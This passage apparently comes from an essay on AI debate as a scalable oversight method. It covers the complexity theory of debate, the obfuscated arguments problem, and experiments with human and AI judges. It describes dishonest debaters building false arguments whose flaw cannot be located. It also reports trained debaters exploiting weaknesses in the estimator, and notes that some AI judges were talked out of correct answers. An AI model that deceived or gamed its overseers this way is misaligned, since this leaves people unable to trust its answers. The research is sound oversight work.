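Halving also fails when the computation involves chance. Suppose Alice reports a simulation in which a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row. Bob can't point to a false step, because any single toss could have come up heads, but the whole sequence has a probability of less than one in 10^30. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. In the 2023 paper's solution, the debaters produce the random numbers together. Each names a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either debater picks at random,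 the result is random whatever the other does.

### Earlier judges with two provers

Complexity theorists had already studied judges who listen to two rivals. In their model, an efficient verifier exchanges private messages with two provers of unlimited computing power, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that a single round of questions and answers is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With polynomially many rounds, the verifier can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. AI debaters normally read everything the other has said, and polynomially many rounds of that kind of debate can settle only the problems in PSPACE.

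Kol and Raz wanted to let a customer with a small computer hand a large computation to two competing cloud services. If at least one service is reliable, the customer will very probably identify the right answer. Developers who train AI debaters can't assume that at least one debater is reliable, but Barnes and colleagues tell their judges to assume it. They argue that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy with a judge who assumes this, both debaters do best by being honest, so it doesn't matter how the judge would handle two liars.

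*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) shows that the judge can be weaker still, with a memory that stays the same size however long the input is. The disputed computation moves several pointers along the input, and the prover reports the symbol under each one. The judge can follow only one pointer, so they choose it by coin tosses hidden from the prover and catch any lie about it. If the prover lies about a different pointer, the opponent concedes the round so that the lie can't prolong the debate for ever, and a new round starts with a new secret choice. By Gezer's formula, 35 rounds with four pointers bring the chance of failure below 1 per cent. The method works for every problem in P.

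### Cross-examination

If the computation is short enough to write out, Alice and Bob don't need to halve it. In the 2023 paper, Alice writes down every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Suppose that they disagree about Leibniz's multiplication, 1,677 × 365, and Alice writes:

1. 1,677 × 5 = 8,385
2. 1,677 × 60 = 100,720
3. 1,677 × 300 = 503,100
4. 8,385 + 100,720 + 503,100 = 612,205

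Bob points to line 2. The judge multiplies 1,677 by 60, gets 100,620, and rules for Bob without looking at the other lines.

To win, Bob had to point to the line where Alice made the mistake. The total in line 4 is also wrong, but Alice added her own figures correctly, so she would have won if he had pointed there. If she had made no mistake, she would have won wherever he pointed.

A judge who finds 1,677 × 60 too hard can ask for smaller steps. Alice then has to multiply 1,677 by 6 one digit at a time, starting from the right. Seven sixes are 42, so she writes 2 and carries 4. The next digit is also 7, and 42 plus the carried 4 is 46, so she should write 6. But to get 100,720, she has to write 7 instead. Bob points to that digit, and the judge needs only the six times table and a small addition to check it.

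Casting out nines would also have exposed the false total without Bob's help, but it would not have shown where the mistake was.

"Cross-examination" originally referred to a different rule, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues introduced it because dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. In their debate about primes, the liar says there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If that includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but then the liar has counted 5 twice, once in each half of the range. If it doesn't, 7 is the only one. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which half the honest debater will attack. Leibniz hoped his notation would prevent such shifts of meaning, whereas Barnes and colleagues try to catch them by questioning. In theory, their rule extends the class of problems that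 debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time.

In the 2023 protocol, an honest debater does only slightly more work than the computation itself requires. But Alice has to write out the whole computation, which is impossible when it has 2^100 steps, so the debaters still need halving for one that long.

### Debate Query Complexity

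In the multiplication, the judge read Bob's choice and one line of Alice's working. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge needs to read in general. They consider a function f that takes a string of n bits and gives 0 or 1. Both debaters know the string, and one argues that the answer is 0 and the other that it is 1. The judge follows fixed instructions and may look up individual bits of the string or of the debate transcript, using each one to decide where to look next.

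The Debate Query Complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits such a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. This assumes that the debater with the right answer plays well, whatever the other debater does.

Their main tool is a bound based on circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If a circuit C computes f, and size(C) is the number of gates in it, then

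DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size(C)) + 3

Here size(C) is the number of gates, and log₂(size(C)) is the number of binary digits needed to name one of them. The proof uses cross-examination. Alice, who argues for 0, writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate. The judge reads the name and three more bits, which are Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Bob wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs. He also wins if he names the final gate and Alice has written 1 there, because that contradicts her answer of 0.

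In a circuit with 2^20 (1,048,576) gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate. The judge reads those and the three bits Alice wrote for the gate's two inputs and its output, 23 bits in all. If Bob names gate 700,001, an AND gate for which Alice has written the inputs 1 and 0 and the output 1, the judge can rule for him immediately. Each doubling of the circuit adds only one bit, so the judge reads 33 bits for a circuit with about a billion gates.

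No judge can do much better if every bit of the input can affect the answer. The value of each bit the judge reads can determine which of two places they look next, so a judge who reads 20 bits has at most about a million places they might ever look. A judge therefore has to read at least 20 bits when the input has a million. Coin flips make Freivalds's matrix check fast but hardly help here, since a judge who flips coins and is wrong up to a third of the time still has to read at least 17 bits.

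The main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

The right-hand side is the set of all functions f whose DQC is O(log n), meaning at most some fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input's length. On the left, "/poly" means that a computer may also use a string of extra information for each input length. The string can be polynomially long but must be the same for all inputs of that length. The "/poly" is needed because the definition of DQC allows a different judge for each length, without requiring a general method for constructing the judges.

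Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly by reading so few bits. They start with the 2018 debate and give the judge's work to the debaters. In the debate about primes, the judge had to check that the subtotals added up at each stage. Now Alice writes out those additions too, and Bob points to one. The converse also holds: every problem that such a judge can decide is in PSPACE/poly. Because the judge reads so few bits, there are only polynomially many places to look. The debaters can therefore leave out the rounds the judge never looks at, and the judge's instructions fit into a look-up table, which becomes the crib sheet.

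For a million-bit input, the bound is only 43 bits if the judge's original procedure takes a circuit of n² gates, and 63 bits if it takes n³ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. Their figure is too low because O(log n) omits a constant factor.

### What the count leaves out

DQC puts no limit on the length of the transcript. In the example with a million gates, Alice writes a million bits and the judge reads three of them, plus Bob's 20. Somebody still has to store the whole transcript, and Bob has to search through it. The main theorem guarantees a transcript of polynomial length, but a polynomial such as n³ allows 10^18 bits for a million-bit input.

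The debaters' work does not count either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume both debaters are all-powerful and list the effect of limited computing power as an open problem.

The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake. A person who misread one bit in a hundred would misread at least one of 23 bits about a fifth of the time. People's mistakes also follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. A judge who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 would usually be right about a randomly chosen line of arithmetic, but if Alice's correct working includes 7 × 8 = 56 anywhere, a dishonest Bob can point to that line and win. Such errors may also multiply in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that, for some problems, each wrong verdict can cause many wrong answers, so the debaters' error rate stays well above the judge's.

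Everyone must also know how the circuit is wired before the debate starts. Otherwise the judge couldn't tell which two values feed gate 700,001, or whether it is an AND gate.

The disputed matter is therefore already a calculation in an agreed notation. Once Leibniz's two philosophers had written their dispute in his characters, cross-examination could have saved them from checking every line, but it would not have helped them find the characters. The friend they called in could have ruled after looking at one line, provided that the philosopher who objected had found the right one.

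When the lines of a proof are formal, a computer can often check them for errors without an opponent's help. An opponent would need only 25 bits to identify one line of the 17-million-line proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but this is unnecessary because Lean checks every line. An opponent is more useful when the computation is too long for any machine to repeat, or when each check needs a person's judgement, which the 2023 model treats as a black box.

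## What happens when nobody can find the false step?

In the dispute over Leibniz's multiplication, Bob won because he could point to line 2. If he had only cast out nines, he would have known that Alice's total was wrong but not which line was wrong. He could then have checked all four lines. But if her argument had more lines than any computer could check, he might lose even though he knew her answer was false.

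Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know it has one.

### A hidden factor

The usual example is about prime numbers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody is known to have found. A computer can still show almost at once that it isn't prime, because some tests for primality don't look for factors. One relies on Fermat's theorem that if N is an odd prime, 2 to the power of N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 15, that power is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows, without finding the factors 3 and 5, that 15 is not prime.

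Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root. She divides that range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten sub-claims is false. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that quickly.

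Bob can guess, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Alice then divides the interval he chose into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. After about 300 rounds, the interval contains a single number. The judge will almost certainly find that this number is not a factor, and will rule for Alice.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she doesn't need to. She can divide up a range quickly, while Bob would have to solve a problem that the best computers can't solve. In this case lying is easier than refuting the lie, the opposite of what Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018.

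If the judge required Bob to find the flaw or lose, Alice could win with any false argument that is complicated enough. The opposite rule, under which Bob wins by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, would let him defeat every long argument, including the true ones. Whether the argument is true or false, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is sound, and another who says it probably has a mistake but can't say where.

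Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would fool a judge for long. Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than following the proof behind a primality test, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is reassuring, but failing to find factors is not. They were more worried by debates people held about physics problems, such as one about icebergs, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument where nobody could see which half contained the mistake. They say a debater can do this by picking a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for the sub-claim in the same way, and so on. Some of the sub-claims will probably be false, but the debater doesn't know which.

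The honest arguments were long too. Two of them already had about 30 sub-claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a sub-claim to side with the honest debater. These are examples and don't measure how often this happens. Barnes has since said that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

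Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the argument is wrong. The argument must therefore be either short or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make its conclusion wrong. Each protocol that researchers have proposed since then requires one or the other.

### Writing everything out

In the 2023 cross-examination protocol, Alice has to write out her whole argument, and the judge checks only the line that Bob names. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

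This prevents the trick with the intervals. To show that RSA-2048 has no factor below its square root, Alice would have to write out more than 10^300 divisions, so she can't make the argument. If an argument is short enough for Alice to write, Bob can test every line of it and will find any mistake.

If human answers are exact, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of questions for the human doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But the method covers only conclusions that somebody could, with enough patience, have checked by reading everything. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. An expert may also be right for reasons that would take a layperson years to follow step by step, and then no written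 argument is short enough to be usable.

The method also takes more work when human judgement is fuzzy. In one example, a researcher asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and has to estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is there. If she estimates three quarters and Bob objects, human raters judge whether the flaw is there, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

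Small errors in these estimates can add up. The paper measures this with a number K. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K × δ. In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so in an argument of 10,000 steps, debate no longer reduces the number of answers needed once K reaches about 100.

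Even for K = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question, and guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time. Constants like these usually reflect how a proof was written rather than what a working system would need. But they show that a bound of "a constant number of questions" guarantees little in practice.

### Betting on the sub-claims

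In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, Bob only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, not find the flaw. Alice has to show that he is wrong, but she doesn't have to write everything out.

Take the ten intervals again. Bob knows that exactly one of Alice's sub-claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice must now choose an interval and say whether 90 per cent is too high or too low. Suppose this is the last round, so the judge checks the interval she chooses. If she says "too low" and the interval has no factor, she wins 0.1, the difference between Bob's 0.9 and the truth. If the interval does contain the factor, she loses 0.9. Since she doesn't know where the factor is, her expected gain is

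0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average. Her ignorance protected her when Bob had to find the flaw, but now it stops her from winning.

In a longer debate, the sub-claim Alice picks becomes the new main claim. She breaks it down, Bob gives new probabilities, and she can win points if these don't fit his earlier ones. She also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob has to tell the truth or face the judge.

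An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, if ρ is 4 and each sub-claim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance. The limit must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

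The intervals fail this test. Suppose the number is prime, and Bob dishonestly says that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 10 percentage points on each interval. If Alice divides an interval into ten again, he can spread his error more thinly, to 1 point each, and then to 0.1. With three levels and the rewards set for ρ = 4, Alice loses 1/256 at the start because of his lie and wins back only 1/1,000 at the end. Bob therefore gains by lying, and an honest Alice loses with a correct argument. Setting ρ to 10 would fix this, but her reward for honesty would then fall to 1/10,000, even though there are only 1,000 intervals at the bottom and someone could check them all.

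Brown-Cohen and colleagues deliberately accept that the protocol rejects true unstable arguments along with false ones, because it can't distinguish them. An honest Alice needs a stable argument and must know the answer to every sub-claim in it. She can then expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. If Bob plays well, a dishonest Alice can expect almost no reward, averaged over many questions.

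Bob needs a lot of computation to play well. He has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims, and with q sub-claims the bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q). That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The proof therefore assumes that q is small and fixed. It also shows only that a good strategy exists for Bob. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting any pattern in his estimates that Alice could exploit, but each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has.

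Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so Alice has to commit to hers first. Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones. If Alice were much stronger, the guarantee would fail.

The main theorem in the original version was wrong because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it should have used marginal ones. A marginal probability is the chance that a sub-claim is true by itself, while a conditional one depends on whether other sub-claims are true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, joined as authors, and fixed it in the July 2026 revision.

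Bob's estimates give each interval's sub-claim, on its own, a 90 per cent chance of being true, but they also imply that if the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. If the number is in fact prime, he has made one glaring error in his conditional probabilities but ten small errors in his marginal ones. In the revised protocol, the next round tests Bob's marginal probability for the sub-claim Alice picks, so she can catch only a small error. The definition therefore has to meet a stricter condition, requiring that many small marginal errors can't overturn the conclusion.

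Barnes called the formal work impressive, but commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the protocol does not solve the examples in which she first met the problem. She said it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed that the paper shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes would like a protocol that can identify cases where the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. For instance, mathematicians can quickly see whether a lemma in the proof of a primality test is right, but nobody can do the same for a claim about an interval.

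An early attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or produced debates that carried no information. Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence. The model was very small, they used the uncorrected protocol, and they trained Bob to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas in the theorem's game he tries to beat Alice.

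### Sampling instead of searching

In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It works for the same class of stable arguments, but Bob doesn't have to estimate any probabilities.

1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has already agreed on a rule for getting from the sub-claims to the conclusion, such as a majority vote.
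2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and it becomes the new main claim.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a human judge decides the sub-claim they have reached.

Suppose that a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If she is wrong about the majority, then at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which papers are bad, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of catching her, slightly more than 1/4. Ten independent picks would raise that to about 95 per cent.

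Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One false paper among the 50 would overturn the majority. Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of picking it, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it. Under the new protocol, he can instead show that one error would overturn the result. Alice then loses, even if all 50 papers are sound.

The general measure of sensitivity comes from complexity theory, where it has the name fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. If the weights are t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_q, then

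ρ = the smallest possible value of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

If the majority is 66 papers out of 99, it takes 17 errors to overturn it, so Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. The total weight, ρ, is then 66/17, or just under 4. If the majority is 50 out of 99, one error is enough, so each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. This ρ is the same number as in the corrected definition of stability.

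Bob also uses the weights to sample sub-claims, picking each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims are enough to overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false sub-claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

He does the same at each level, and after d levels he has reached a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Checking everything would mean looking at q^d claims. The table shows the effect of three levels with 99 sub-claims at each step, which gives 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom.

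| What Alice claims at each step | ρ | Bob's chance of catching a lie at one level, at least | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the 99 sub-claims are true, and a majority is enough | about 4 | 1/4 | 64 |
| 50 of the 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1/50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 99 | 1/99 | 970,299 |

With ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Running about 300 debates, each ending with one question for the judge, raises that minimum to 99 per cent. If all 99 sub-claims have to be true, sampling saves no work compared with checking every one.

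The guarantee is better than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for each question rather than on average, and Bob can follow the same rule against any Alice, including one who knows exactly where the flaw is. But true but sensitive arguments still lose, an honest Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim she proposes, and the number of debates grows quickly with depth. With ρ = 4, the same result takes 64 debates for three levels and about a million for ten, and no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better.

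The same claim can have both a sensitive argument and a robust one. To defend the claim that a number is prime, Alice can use the Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of Fermat's, instead of intervals. It checks the number against various trial values. A prime passes for all of them, but an odd number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter. If Alice falsely says that her number passes for all of them, at least three quarters of her sub-claims are false, so Bob will probably expose her by checking one at random.

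In that case the judge could pick the trial value without Bob's help. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove something similar for computations that depend on human answers. If the result stays the same when a small fraction of these answers change, a judge can verify it by questioning one AI system and spot-checking some of the answers. Chen and colleagues prefer this method because debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all. Debate is also more flexible, because Alice can decide how to break down a claim as she goes, whereas this method needs the whole computation laid out in advance. But a judge may not need a second debater if the argument is robust and follows a fixed plan.

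### Long proofs and many reasons

None of these papers applies its results to Leibniz, but their definitions imply that the kind of argument he most admired, the formal proof, is as sensitive as an argument of its length can be. A formal proof is valid only if every step is valid. That makes it a conjunction, and its sensitivity, ρ, equals its number of steps, so a proof with 100 steps has a ρ of 100.

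The length of an argument matters if the person checking the steps can make mistakes. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error that the checker misses, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 steps of an argument are sound is then 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Leibniz's 1669 treatise on conditional contracts contains 375 theorems. If each had the same 1 per cent risk, the probability that all of them are sound would be about 0.02. Leibniz tried to make reasoning safer by breaking it into small steps, which are easier to check. But this also increases the number of steps, so the error rate per step has to fall faster than the number of steps rises for the whole argument to become more reliable.

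Long chains of reasoning suit machines because length does no harm if the checker makes no mistakes. Lean checks every line of the 17-million-line proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, so the last line is as safe as the first. A person who missed only one in a million errors would still expect to miss about 17 if every line were wrong, and one serious miss would be enough to let a false proof pass.

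Fallible judges do better with arguments that have redundant support. Suppose that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. The judge would have to get at least 17 of those 66 wrong to reverse the majority. If the judge gets one paper in ten wrong and the mistakes are independent, this happens less than once in 4,000 times. A reversal is more likely if the mistakes share a cause, such as a faulty dataset that many of the papers used. But with an error rate of 1 per cent per paper, the definition of ρ still limits the risk to about 4 per cent, however the mistakes are related.

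This kind of argument is closer to Leibniz's balance of reasons than to his calculus. No single paper proves the conclusion, and the judge can reject several of them and still reach the same verdict.

Mathematics has some redundancy too. A mistake in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, and other people can often repair the proof or find a different one. Several independent proofs support a theorem much as several studies support a medical claim, although Lean can verify a theorem from a single proof.

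Asking three people about each step and taking the majority answer also makes a chain more reliable. If each person is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the chance that the judges are right about all 100 steps rises from 37 per cent to 97 per cent. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving used majority voting, an idea of von Neumann's, to argue that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but they used the definition of stability that turned out to be wrong. Under the corrected definition, three votes per step don't make a 100-step chain less sensitive, because two wrong votes on any one step still break it, and ρ rises from 100 to 150. Voting protects the judge against chance errors, but not against Alice, who can choose her errors and still needs only one false step.

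Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for fuzzier ones. But some important questions, such as those about legal contracts, may not divide neatly into those two kinds. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose contracts as their main example of work that needs oversight, because every passage has to be right and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. A contract is as sensitive to small errors as a proof, but Lean can't check what its clauses mean to a court.

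## How well do real judges decide debates?

When no program can check the disputed step, a person or an AI model has to judge it, and most of the theory assumes that the judge is right. Experiments measure how often that is true. The experimenters pick questions whose answers they already know, let AI debaters argue, and count the judge's correct verdicts. They usually compare the result with how well the judge does without help and how well the judge does with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In most studies the experimenters assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time.

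In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one and two turns on reading-comprehension questions, but these didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Later experiments did better by letting the debaters read and quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that people chose the right one of two answers 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate. AI judges scored 48, 54 and 76 per cent. But a judge who can't see the story gains a lot just from reading quotations, so Kenton and colleagues included tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy,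 which they admit is a weak baseline because the consultant so often argues for a wrong answer. The results were mixed when they compared debate with the judge answering alone.

### Human judges

The fullest recent evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues released in October 2026. They chose ten subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned them, holding back an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights weren't viable.

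Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. They were told not to look anything up. The study analysed 507 people across five versions of the experiment, and nobody judged more than one debate. In each version, roughly half the participants started with the wrong general belief, so the study could detect both corrections and new mistakes.

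In the main version, 92 people answered a question before and after reading a debate about it. The number who chose the true statement rose from 38 (41.3 per cent) to 53 (57.6 per cent). Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way.

Consultancy changed more minds but didn't improve accuracy. Of 80 people, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a bigger increase than after debate. In earlier consultancies with human judges, many of the judges' errors came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

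A score of 57.6 per cent (53 out of 92) is low for a choice between two statements. Tossing a coin would give 46 right answers on average, and 53 or more about 9 per cent of the time. The study gives good evidence that debate improved on people's first answers, but only weak evidence that their final answers were better than chance. They began below 50 per cent partly because many of them held a false general belief that made the false statement attractive. Among the 45 people with such a belief, right answers rose from 9 to 20, so most were still wrong after the debate. Among the other 47, right answers rose from 29 to 33.

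A developer who trained an AI on verdicts like these would reward the wrong side about two times in five. Carro and colleagues tried to get better verdicts from the same kind of judge. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a majority vote, which was right in 45 groups. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 47 groups, or 65.3 per cent. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75 per cent of the time, but they supplied only about 28 per cent of the verdicts. Discussion didn't help. In a version where people discussed the debate in a chat room, 63.0 per cent were right beforehand and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

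All these questions had short factual answers, and no subject expert checked the statements. The study tests whether debate can correct a mistaken belief, not whether a judge can follow a long argument. Most of the questions also fall outside Leibniz's calculation, which took the facts as given. A participant who didn't know whether the United States had banned supersonic flights, and couldn't look it up, could only decide which debater sounded more believable.

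### AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, which could already answer most of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 84.8 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 90.4 per cent afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 per cent to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no clear change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 per cent to 47.5 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

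One likely reason the results differ from those with human judges is that a judge who already knows the answer has little to learn from a debate and can still be talked out of it. In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief, then had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate. Judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while those who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel mixed models. The test is artificial because the false beliefs came from instructions, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

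*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains more specifically when an AI judge benefits from debate. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which requires working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard from the first model without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy than the usual one because the consultant defends an answer it reached itself.

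Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approved everything would score below 50 out of 100, even if most of the solutions were correct. The last column of the table is based on a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and gives the share in which the judge had tested the solution itself.

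| Debaters and judge | Task | Points gained by adding a critic | Judge tested the solution: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
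| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first three judges benefited, mainly because they stopped approving so many wrong solutions. There, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept testing things for itself. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less testing once a critic had spoken. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were a witness statement. Because these two conditions always held or failed together, the five pairings can't show which matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points.

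A program either handles a given input or doesn't, so the judges in the last two rows could have checked for themselves, as Leibniz meant his readers to, but they relied on testimony instead.

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first objection. In the three pairings that had benefited, 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts stayed the same. This counts against debate as the theory describes it, where each exchange narrows the dispute until the judge can settle what remains. In these tasks one good objection was enough, perhaps because the solution was so short that the judges could test all of it without narrowing the dispute first.

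### Letting the debaters agree

Debate did worse in a comparison by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave pairs of strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one was right. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges. In the debate version, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could switch to the other's answer.

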